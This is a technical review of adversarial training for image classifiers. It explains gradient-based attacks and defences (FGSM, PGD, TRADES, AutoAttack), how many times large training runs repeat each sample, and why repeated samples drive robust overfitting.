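# Adversarial training at large data scale: what changes when most samples are seen only once

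## Adversarial training and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model to resist inputs that someone has altered to mislead it. An attack program slightly changes each training sample to raise the model's loss (the measure of error that training reduces), and the model learns from the altered sample. Researchers developed the method mostly on image classifiers, using small datasets that a model went through hundreds of times. Training sets have since grown so large that a model may use most samples only once.

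Most of the evidence comes from two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as horse, ship and truck. The version of ImageNet that robustness researchers use has about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes.

### One altered image

The best-known example is a photograph of a panda, which GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added a faint pattern to the picture, and the network then labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence (the radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks* reprints both pictures with these figures). No pixel value changed by more than 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image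 file can record. An input like the altered picture, which looks the same as the original to a person, is called an adversarial example.

The pattern came from the network itself. For any image x with correct label y, one can compute the gradient of the loss L with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which to push each pixel value to make the loss grow. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) pushes every value by the same small amount ε in that direction:

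$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

where θ stands for the network's weights. Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a simple linear model. If the model computes a weighted sum of n inputs and the weights have average size m, then moving each input by ε in the worst direction shifts the sum by εmn. The shift grows with n while the change to any single input stays at ε, and even a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, their network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples after ordinary training and 17.9% after training on FGSM examples. Training on random noise left the error at 86% or more.

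The perturbation budget ε is the largest change an attack may make. Researchers usually measure that change by L∞ distance, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define as the maximum change to any one coordinate. An attack may therefore change every pixel, each by up to ε. Image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to eight, about 3% of the range.

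### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each sample with the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

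Each training step handles the formula's two problems in turn. In the inner problem, the attack searches for the change δ that raises the loss on the image the most, while the weights stay fixed. The optimiser then works on the outer problem, adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the altered image, which now stays fixed. A new attack starts on the next batch, against the updated weights. A survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Adversarial Training*, still describes recent methods in this form.

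The outer step needs justification because the worst δ itself depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the true worst case can be used to reduce the worst-case loss. Real networks aren't smooth everywhere, and the attack finds only an approximate worst case, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on experiment, finding that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily when they trained this way.

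### Projected gradient descent

The standard inner attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which is FGSM with many small steps. It starts from a random change δ⁰ inside the budget and repeats

$$\delta^{t} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta^{t-1},\, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π clips each entry of the perturbation to [−ε, ε]. PGD-k means k such steps. The usual training settings for CIFAR-10 are ten steps of 2/255 with a budget of ε = 8/255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) also uses these settings. Ten steps can change a pixel value by up to 20/255, and the permitted interval is 16/255 wide, so the attack can reach either edge from any starting point in the interval.

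The extra steps matter a good deal. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) trained an ImageNet classifier on one-step attacks. At a budget of 8/255, it classified 74.5% of images correctly under a one-step attack and 3.0% under an iterative one. It had learned to handle one predictable kind of alteration. Mądry and colleagues' network, trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD-7, kept 45.8% accuracy under PGD-20.

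They also considered running PGD several times from different random starting points and keeping the worst result. They saw no benefit in doing this during training, because each image would get a fresh start the next time it came up. That reason doesn't apply to a sample the model sees only once. Even then, using a single start probably does little harm, since they found that PGD ended at very similar loss values from 100,000 random starts around the same image.

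### TRADES

Many later methods use a different loss, TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. It starts from a piece of bookkeeping. A model that fails on an attacked image either had the original wrong already, or had it right but with a decision boundary so close that the attack could push the image across. The robust error is the sum of the two, and TRADES gives each its own term:

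$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,L\big(p_\theta(x),\, y\big) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second penalizes predictions that change under attack. Here p_θ(x) is the model's list of class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two such lists differ. The weight β controls how heavily changed predictions are penalized. Zhang and colleagues wrote this weight as 1/λ and allowed other measures of difference. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) uses the β notation, and *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses the KL version. Values of 5 or 6 for β are common on CIFAR-10.

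The inner attack is still PGD, but it now increases the difference between the two predictions instead of the loss on the label. At the original image, this difference and its gradient are both zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. The algorithm therefore adds a tiny amount of random noise first. Only the first term uses the correct label, so the penalty can also use unlabelled images.

### What a robustness score measures

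Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy should be the share that it classifies correctly under every change within the budget, but nobody can compute that for useful networks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) points out that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. So researchers run an attack and report the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly. This score is an upper bound, because the attack can miss harmful changes, and a weak attack gives a loose bound. Researchers use test images because a model does better on images it has trained on. Late in adversarial training, robust accuracy can even keep rising on the training images while it falls on the test images, which researchers call robust overfitting.

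Researchers commonly measure robustness with AutoAttack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks and counted a model as failing on an image if any of them succeeded. Two are versions of PGD that use different losses and set their own step size, starting large and halving it when progress stalls. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that changes its classification. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries random changes, using the model's output scores as feedback. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. It excludes randomised models and others that mainly make gradients hard to use.

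A model's robustness score depends on the attack used to test it. Zhang and colleagues tested a TRADES model for CIFAR-10 with several attacks at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on the same model.

| Test | Accuracy of the same model |
|---|---|
| No attack | 84.92% |
| C&W | 81.24% |
| DeepFool | 61.38% |
| PGD-20 | 56.61% |
| PGD-1000 | 56.43% |
| AutoAttack | 53.08% |

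Increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 1,000 lowered accuracy under attack by less than 0.2 percentage points, while the more varied set of attacks lowered it by more than a further three points. A large step count is therefore poor evidence that a test is strong.

Papers use the label "C&W", named after Carlini and Wagner, for different tests. Sometimes, as with Mądry and colleagues, it means PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss, which is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class. Bartoldson and colleagues run 40 PGD steps on that loss as a substitute for AutoAttack that takes less compute. They put the result about one point above AutoAttack's, but the C&W entry in the table is 28 points above AutoAttack's.

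Subtracting a fixed amount from every score doesn't correct for a weak test, because some models resist a particular attack for reasons that have little to do with robustness. PGD usually climbs the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks towards zero as the model's confidence in the correct class approaches 100%. On a very confident model, the computer may round the gradient to exactly zero, which leaves PGD without a direction to move in. Croce and Hein showed this by dividing one model's output scores by a constant. All its classifications stayed the same, but PGD found many more adversarial examples. They also tested 49 models without random components and got a lower figure than the original paper for all but one, by more than ten points for 13 of them. The order of the models changed too. On CIFAR-10, a defence by Zhang and Xu had a higher published score than one by Carmon and colleagues,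 68.7% against 62.5%, but a much lower score under AutoAttack, 36.45% against 59.53%.

AutoAttack's score is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, since other attacks sometimes lower it slightly. A target of 100% also seems wrong, because a change within 8/255 can occasionally make an image unclear to people as well. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three people and GPT-4 the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best model, and judged that 727 of them no longer clearly showed their labelled class. They estimate that average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set is about 90%. This figure is rough because all three people belonged to the research team.

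### The trade-off with clean accuracy

Making a model more robust usually lowers its clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 with different penalty weights and measured robust accuracy with PGD-20. Increasing the weight from 0.1 to 1 raised robust accuracy from 26.53% to 44.68% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.31% to 87.01%. Increasing it further to 5 added only about six points of robust accuracy, for a total of 50.64%, and lowered clean accuracy by about five more points, to 81.72%.

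They also built an example in which the conflict is unavoidable, by cutting a line into strips of width ε and labelling them alternately positive and negative. A classifier that labels every strip correctly makes no errors on unaltered points, but an attacker can move any point into a neighbouring strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong half the time with or without an attack. The example depends on the correct label changing within the attack budget, which is rare for photographs at 8/255, so it doesn't show how much of the loss in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is unavoidable. Some of the loss evidently is avoidable, because Bartoldson and colleagues used a larger network and 500 million training samples, nearly all generated, to reach 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack, compared with 84.92% and 53.08% for the TRADES model in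 the table.

### What one training step costs

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute because the attack runs inside every training step. Bartoldson and colleagues measure this compute in forward passes, where one forward pass is the work of running an image through the network once. A backward pass, which computes gradients, takes as much work as about two forward passes if it includes gradients for the weights, and about one if it only computes the gradient for the image. An ordinary training step consists of one forward pass and one full backward pass, which is equivalent to about three forward passes.

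In a TRADES step with a 10-step attack, each attack step needs a forward pass and a cheap backward pass, so ten steps cost 20 units. One more forward pass gives the prediction on the unaltered image that the attack compares against, which makes 21. The weight update then runs both the clean and the altered image forward (2 units) and backward with full gradients (4 units), for another 6. The total is

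$$(10 \times 2 + 1) + (2 + 4) = 27$$

or nine times the cost of ordinary training. Reusing the clean prediction would save one unit. By the same count a k-step attack costs 2k + 7 units, so a two-step attack would bring the total down to 11. These costs apply to every draw, meaning every use of one sample in a training step, whether the sample is new or the model has already seen it a hundred times.

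## How many times a training sample is used

Because each draw takes the same amount of compute, the number of draws is a good measure of the length of a training run. The repetition count is the number of draws from a dataset divided by the number of distinct samples in it, which is the average number of times the model uses each sample. A run that makes 20 million draws from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images has a repetition count of 400, while single-pass training has a count of about one.

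The model rarely gets exactly the same input when an image is drawn again, because the attack starts over and most training programs also crop or mirror the image at random. The repetition count is the number of times the original image is used, regardless of these changes. The calculation also assumes that every file is distinct, so any duplicates in a web dataset make the true count higher.

### What "epoch" means in CIFAR-10 papers

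An epoch normally means one pass through the training set, so the number of epochs equals the number of times each sample is used. Many CIFAR-10 papers that add computer-generated images instead define an epoch as 50,000 draws, whatever the size of the dataset. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) say they use this definition so that runs with and without generated images take equally long when the number of epochs and the batch size are the same.

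Counting epochs this way makes it easy to compare how much compute different runs use, but it can mislead readers about how often each image is used. One model trained for 400 epochs with 1 million generated images and used each of them 14 times on average. Another trained for 2,000 epochs with 50 million generated images and used each only 1.6 times on average.

Bartoldson and colleagues use "epoch" in both senses. They describe training on 5 million images as 100 traditional CIFAR-10 epochs, although the model sees each image once, and elsewhere they use the word for one pass through a set of 100 million. Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, avoid this ambiguity by giving the length of a run in samples. Their standard ImageNet run uses 256 million samples, counting repeats, which is 200 passes through the dataset.

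### Real and generated images need separate counts

Most of the large CIFAR-10 runs mix real photographs with generated ones in every batch. If a run makes T draws and takes a share r of them from the real images, the two counts are

$$R_{\text{real}} = \frac{rT}{n_{\text{real}}}, \qquad R_{\text{gen}} = \frac{(1-r)T}{n_{\text{gen}}}$$

where n is the number of distinct images of each kind. Wang, Pang and colleagues call r the "original-to-generated ratio", but a value of 0.3 means that 30% of the draws are real images, not that there are three real images for every ten generated ones.

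*PUMA* (Maroto and Frossard, 2024), a study of which training images to leave out and which to attack less strongly, used these settings with 1 million generated images. Training lasted 400 epochs of 50,000 draws, or 20 million draws in total. The model used each real image about 120 times (6 million draws) and each generated image about 14 times (14 million draws). The average across all 1.05 million images is 19 uses, which isn't close to either figure.

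Adding more generated images reduces how often each one is used, but doesn't change the count for real images. Maroto and Frossard also trained with 200,000 and 10 million generated images. At the same mix of real and generated images, each generated image is used on average 70 times in the first case and 1.4 times in the second, while each real image is still used 120 times. A longer run raises both counts. The largest CIFAR-10 runs have many more generated images and are also much longer, so they use each generated image only once or twice but repeat the real ones more often than smaller runs do.

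The most robust model from Bartoldson and colleagues is the extreme case. They planned 500 million draws from three generated sets of 100 million images each, with 1.5 passes through two of the sets and two through the third. RobustBench also lists 300 million synthetic images for this model. They mixed in one real image for every seven generated ones. If the total stayed at 500 million draws, 62.5 million of them were real images, each used 1,250 times, and the generated sets had about 1.3, 1.3 and 1.75 passes.

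The table gives the counts for these and several larger datasets. ImageNet-21K is a collection of labelled photographs that includes the standard ImageNet. LAION-400M and DataComp-1B consist of captioned images from the web.

| Training run | Source | Draws | Distinct images | Repetition count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 alone, 400 epochs | Wang, Pang and colleagues | 20 million | 50,000 | 400 |
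| CIFAR-10 with 1 million generated: real images | Maroto and Frossard | 6 million | 50,000 | 120 |
| The same run: generated images | Maroto and Frossard | 14 million | 1 million | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 with 10 million generated: generated images | Maroto and Frossard | 14 million | 10 million | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 with 50 million generated: real images | Wang, Pang and colleagues | 20 million | 50,000 | 400 |
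| The same run: generated images | Wang, Pang and colleagues | 80 million | 50 million | 1.6 |
| Scaling experiments, generated images only | Bartoldson and colleagues | 5–100 million | 5–100 million | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 with 300 million generated: real images | Bartoldson and colleagues | 62.5 million | 50,000 | 1,250 |
| The same run: generated images | Bartoldson and colleagues | 437.5 million | 300 million | 1.5 |
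| ImageNet-21K, 100-class version | Maroto and Frossard | 5.35 million | 5.3 million | 1.0 |
| ImageNet | Wang, Li and colleagues | 256 million | 1.28 million | 200 |
| ImageNet-21K, longer run | Wang, Li and colleagues | 789 million | 13 million | 61 |
| LAION-400M | Wang, Li and colleagues | 2.56 billion | 400 million | 6.4 |
| DataComp-1B | Wang, Li and colleagues | 5.12 billion | 1.3 billion | 3.9 |

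The last four rows leave out a short final stage of 38.4 million draws on larger images with a stronger attack. If all of these draws came from ImageNet, they added 30 uses of each ImageNet image, so even the web-scale models trained on one small dataset many times.

### Why the counts fall towards one

The compute budget limits the number of draws but not the number of distinct images. Using each of 50 million generated images 400 times, as in the first row of the table, would take 20 billion draws, 200 times as many as Wang, Pang and colleagues made in their longest run with that dataset. A generator can always produce more images, and as it does, each image is used fewer times unless the training budget grows as fast.

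*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) describes an even larger web-crawled dataset of 100 billion image-text pairs. The 5.12 billion draws in the DataComp-1B run could have covered at most about 5% of these pairs.

A count above one on a large dataset is often the result of filtering a larger pool. DataComp-1B contains 1.3 billion pairs selected from 12.8 billion candidates, and the same training run on the whole pool would have left at least 60% of the images unused. The 100-billion-pair dataset also has a filtered version with 5 billion pairs, which 5.12 billion draws would go through about once. For the 1-million-image CIFAR-10 set, Wang, Pang and colleagues generated 5 million images, scored them with an ordinary classifier and kept the top fifth of each class. Keeping all 5 million would have lowered the count from 14 to about 3.

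Bartoldson and colleagues used each image once in their scaling experiments for a different reason. They were measuring how robustness depends on model size and the amount of data, and repeating images would have made it harder to see how a new image affects robustness.

### Drawing with and without replacement

An average of one use per image doesn't mean that the model uses every image once. A program that draws without replacement shuffles the dataset and works through it, so after one pass it has used each image exactly once. With replacement, it picks every image independently of its earlier picks, and some images come up repeatedly while others never do. For n images and a repetition count of R, the chance that a particular image never comes up is

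$$\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{Rn} \approx e^{-R}$$

and the chance that it comes up exactly k times is about e^(−R)R^k/k!, the Poisson distribution.

| Average uses per image | Never drawn | Drawn once | Drawn more than once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 1.6 | 20% | 32% | 48% |
| 4 | 2% | 7% | 91% |

When each image is drawn once on average, 37% of the images are never used and 26% are used at least twice. About 63% of draws show the model a new image, and the other 37% repeat one it has already seen.

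Wang, Pang and colleagues sampled with replacement, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. Their 2,000-epoch run with 50 million generated images therefore probably never used about 10 million of them, and used nearly half more than once. They also ran 400-epoch tests with up to 50 million images, where about three-quarters of the largest set was never used.

Bartoldson and colleagues drew without replacement, but some images were still repeated in their scaling experiments, for two reasons. First, batches have a fixed size, so rounding can make a nominal epoch slightly longer than 50,000 draws. In their example, an epoch has 51,200 draws, so 100 epochs would repeat 120,000 of 5 million images, or 2.4%. Second, computing jobs had a 12-hour limit, and when a job restarted, the program reshuffled the whole dataset, including images it had already used. If that happened once, exactly halfway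 through a pass, about a quarter of the images would be used twice and another quarter not at all.

To see whether this mattered, they compared training that restarted with a new shuffle against training that continued in the old order. They found no notable difference in performance, but still saved and restored the order for their most robust models. The result is good evidence that a few accidental second uses don't spoil a single-pass experiment, but it can't show that 14 or 120 uses are harmless.

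### Repetition in language models

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated text more precisely, although in language models of 23 to 361 million parameters and without adversarial training. A token, the unit of text that a model reads, was worth 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens on its second use. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after four or five passes when training was short for the model's size, and after about ten when it was long.

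The effect of repetition also depends on the sizes of the model and the dataset. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) found that repetition does more harm when the model is large compared with the amount of distinct text. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) bases the claim in its title on runs of 100 passes over 0.2 to 2 billion tokens. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, when training on long worked solutions, several passes over a smaller set could beat training on more distinct examples with the same compute.

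These results make it plausible that using an image twice has nearly the same effect as using it once, as the resampling check also suggests. They are a poor guide to more than two uses in adversarial training, because they measure performance on ordinary text rather than under attack.

### Where "seen once" is accurate

Maroto and Frossard write that in the large-data regime "most data is used once", and they use this to rule out methods that adjust the attack on a sample over several uses. This is almost exactly true of their ImageNet-21K run but not of their main CIFAR-10 experiments, where the model trains on a typical generated image 13 more times after the first. With 10 million generated images it is roughly true, though random sampling would still repeat about 40% of them.

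Most training samples are seen only once in the scaling experiments of Bartoldson and colleagues. Single-pass training can produce very robust models. One of their models, trained in a single pass on generated images alone, reached 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best model from Wang, Pang and colleagues, which used each real image about 400 times, reached 70.69%. The two runs differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't show that avoiding repetition caused the improvement.

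Their most robust model is a borderline case. If the real images displaced draws evenly from the three generated sets, training used about 54% of the generated images once and the rest twice, so the images used once account for only about a third of all draws.

Training on the web datasets uses most images a few times rather than once. The DataComp-1B run makes 3.9 passes through the dataset in shuffled order, so the model sees nearly every image four times. A method that stores something about an image for the next time it appears could work in principle, but the model would change a great deal in between. An image returns after about 1.3 billion draws, compared with about 50,000 in ordinary CIFAR-10 training.

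## Why repeated samples cause robust overfitting

Robust overfitting is a fall in robust test accuracy late in training, and it appears when a model trains adversarially on the same images many times. Ordinary training rarely hurts test accuracy this much, and practitioners often train ordinary classifiers for as long as they can.

### The fall in robust accuracy late in training

Rice, Wong and Kolter measured the effect on several datasets in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). For CIFAR-10, they trained a wide residual network for 200 epochs with PGD-10 at a budget of 8/255, and cut the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Robust error (100% minus robust accuracy) fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut, when the model had trained on each image about 100 times, and rose to 51.4% by the end. Clean error fell slightly over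 the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so the overfitting did not show in clean accuracy.

Other datasets showed the same pattern. SVHN consists of photographed house numbers, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Dataset | Budget | Best robust error | Final robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
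| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The ImageNet result is the hardest to interpret. Rice and colleagues got it by continuing to train a released model, the final error varied a lot between epochs, and the clean error also rose by 13.5 points.

On SVHN, robust performance began to decline before the first cut in the learning rate, so the cut isn't essential to robust overfitting. Smoother learning-rate schedules on CIFAR-10 only made the decline smoother. Larger networks had lower robust error, both at their best and at the end of training, but the gap between their best and final error remained.

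The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the point in training where the model does best on held-out images. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images to choose that point, and compared early stopping with other common remedies using a smaller network on CIFAR-10.

| Remedy | Best robust error | Final robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 46.7% | 46.9% |
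| Penalty on the absolute size of weights (ℓ1) | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| Penalty on squared weights (ℓ2) | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout (masking part of each image) | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images) | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| 500,000 extra images with machine-made labels | 40.2% | 47.1% |

For early stopping, the "final" figure is the error of the model selected using held-out images. Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress in newer methods. Plain PGD training, stopped at its best point, had 42.3% robust error on a test where the reported figure for TRADES was 43.4%. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust error was above 50%.

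None of these experiments changed only the number of repeats. The one with extra images comes closest. It was the only remedy that added distinct photographs and the only one that clearly beat early stopping. Rice and colleagues attribute the gap in that row mainly to large swings between epochs, and saw no severe overfitting.

### Robust classification needs more distinct samples

One reason new images help is that robust classification can need far more data than ordinary classification. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a simple artificial problem. Each sample is a list of d numbers with a label y of +1 or −1:

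$$x = y\,\theta^* + \text{noise}, \qquad \|\theta^*\|_2 = \sqrt{d}$$

The entries of θ* have magnitude about 1, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of up to a constant times d^(1/4). For large d, the noise in any one coordinate hides the class, but a weighted sum of all coordinates can still reveal it.

A single labelled sample is enough for ordinary classification. Using yx as the weights and taking the sign of the weighted sum gives, with high probability, at most 1% error on new samples. For robust classification, Schmidt and colleagues averaged yx over n samples. For budgets ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, this classifier has at most 1% robust error if

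$$n \ge c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

where c is a constant. They also proved a lower bound. At the largest noise level, with θ* itself random, every learning method has an expected robust error of nearly one half, no better than guessing, if

$$n \le c'\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

The first bound follows from Goodfellow and colleagues' result that an attacker can shift a weighted sum by ε times the number of inputs times the average weight size. With one sample, the weights are mostly noise of size d^(1/4), so the attacker can shift the sum by about εd^(5/4), while the class signal is about d. Averaging n samples divides the noise in the weights by √n, so the attacker's shift drops to the size of the class signal when n is about ε²√d.

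Here n counts distinct samples. Using every sample ten times would leave the average, and therefore the classifier, exactly the same.

The number of extra samples needed for robustness depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a problem where every coordinate is either −1 or +1. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer of the two values removes any change smaller than 1, so one sample is again enough. A similar rounding step helped on MNIST, whose images are almost black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off at a much smaller training set size than robust accuracy did.

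These results explain why a model can do well on attacked training images and badly on attacked test images, but not why its test performance gets worse as training continues.

### What the model memorizes

A model can lower its robust training error by memorizing individual images. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2023) describes an extreme case, a classifier that handles most inputs non-robustly but returns a stored label for any input within the attack budget of a training image. It is accurate on clean test images and attacked training images, but fails on attacked test images. Storing N images of D values each takes N × D extra parameters, up to logarithmic factors, while a robust classifier can in the worst case need exponentially many in D. Li and Li also proved that adversarial training leads a small two-layer network to memorize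 in this way on artificial data.

Real networks have enough capacity to memorize their training data under adversarial training. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021), Dong, Xu and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels, which a model can learn only by memorizing them. TRADES still reached nearly 100% robust training accuracy. PGD training failed on the same network because its gradients were too unstable, not because the network was too small.

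Dong and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to one-hot labels, which train the model towards 100% confidence in one class. They argue that some images lie so close to a class boundary that full confidence across the whole perturbation budget is unreasonable, but the model memorizes them anyway late in training. In support, they found no robust overfitting at small budgets. Image difficulty was also similar for two networks trained from different random starts, with a rank correlation of 0.85. When they softened the targets by pulling each prediction towards a running average of the model's earlier predictions for that image, final AutoAttack accuracy rose from 41.84% to 49.62%. Computing this average requires training on the same image repeatedly.

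Some memorized images also harm predictions on others. *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied atypical images, defined as those a model is much more likely to classify correctly if it trained on them. They make up about 40% of the CIFAR-100 training set. The larger network in the study learned to classify almost all of them under attack, but its robust accuracy on similar test images stayed near 10% throughout. Adding the atypical images to the training set lowered a smaller network's robust accuracy on typical test images from 52% to 44%. For example, training on an atypical plate that looks like an apple can make it harder for a network to tell plates from apples.

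In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) measured how much a network relies on features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. This reliance grew until the best point of training, at epoch 108 of 200, and then declined. They argue that wheels help rule out birds and frogs but also raise the score for "truck" on a picture of a car. One-hot labels penalize that higher score, so in their account the model stops using the feature once little else would lower its training loss. The measurements show that this reliance and robustness on test data decline together, but not that one decline causes the other.

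Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace robust overfitting to images whose robust features a particular network can't represent. They trained 60 models of each size on CIFAR-10, using six methods and ten random seeds. Even at their best epochs, all 60 ResNet-18 models misclassified the same 5,217 training images. In a simplified two-layer model, they proved that confident labels on such samples make the network fit the samples' random noise, which eventually overpowers the useful signal. Uncertain targets on those samples suppress the effect.

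The accounts by Dong and colleagues and by Lee and Chung complement each other. After learning what it can from the hard images, the model lowers its loss further by using details peculiar to each one. These details reduce the loss only if the model sees the same image again.

### The argument for single-pass training

To make the case for using each sample once precise, let R(θ) be the average worst-case loss from the min-max objective over the whole population D that the training samples come from. Suppose the current weights are θ_t and the next sample (x, y) is new.

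1. The weights don't depend on the new sample. If the samples are independent draws from D, one pass through them in an order chosen without looking at them is equivalent to drawing a fresh sample at every step, as *Beyond Optimal Rates in Stochastic Optimization* (2026) notes for training in general.
2. The attack finds the exact worst change δ*. By Danskin's theorem, for a smooth loss with a single worst change, the gradient of the worst-case loss on this sample is the ordinary gradient with δ* held fixed.
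3. Averaging over all the samples that could have come next gives the gradient for the population:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t,\, x+\delta^*,\, y)\,\big|\,\theta_t\big] = \nabla R(\theta_t)$$

The training gradient is therefore a noisy but unbiased estimate of the gradient of the population's robust loss. If the program records the training loss before updating the weights, that loss is also an unbiased estimate of R(θ_t), the expected robust loss on test images from the same population.

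When a training run uses each image only once, the loss on each new batch also serves as a validation score. Test loss can still rise, for instance if the updates are too large, but the loss on incoming images will rise too. The gap between training and test loss can reappear if someone measures the loss again on images the model has already used.

The first step fails when a sample is seen a second time, because the weights now depend on that sample. For example, suppose a model with a single weight θ predicts numbers with mean μ and variance 1. Its loss is (θ − x)²/2, there is no attack, and it starts at the best possible value, θ = μ. On a new sample x, the average loss is 0.5 in both training and testing. One update with a learning rate of 0.1 moves θ a tenth of the way towards x. If the same x is used again, its average loss is now 0.405, while the average loss on new numbers has risen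 to 0.505. With further updates on x, θ converges to x and the training loss falls to zero.

The bias begins the second time an image is used, but the harm can take much longer to appear. In experiments by Rice and colleagues, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 kept improving until each image had been used about 100 times. In one of their SVHN runs, which limited the overall size of the attack's change to each image, robust accuracy began to fall after nine uses. A few repeats in a very large dataset may therefore do little damage. But the argument covers only first uses, so the model could still memorize the heavily repeated real images in the largest CIFAR-10 runs.

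### How well the premises hold

PGD-10 doesn't always find the worst change, but the argument about the loss still holds, because the expected loss on a new sample under PGD-10 equals the expected test loss under PGD-10, however weak the attack is. The argument about the gradient holds only approximately, because the weight update treats the change as fixed, while the change that PGD would find depends on the weights. Training can therefore lower the measured loss partly by making harmful changes harder for PGD to find. With ten steps this error may be small, since Mądry and colleagues found similar losses from many random starts, but checking this still requires a stronger attack such as AutoAttack.

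An unbiased gradient can also be very noisy. Dong and colleagues showed that a small change in the weights can abruptly alter the gradient of the PGD loss, because a different perturbation of the image may become the worst one. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024), which analyses single-pass training, assumes that the variance of the gradients is bounded.

**The training and test distributions may differ.** Single-pass training on generated images gives an unbiased gradient for robustness on new generated images, but the CIFAR-10 test set consists of photographs. If the generator makes some classes too uniform or mislabels some images, the model can keep improving on generated images while getting worse on photographs. A validation score computed on new training samples wouldn't reveal this, so a held-out set of real images remains useful. Near-duplicates in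 web data cause a different problem, since training on a second copy of an image is much like training on the same image twice.

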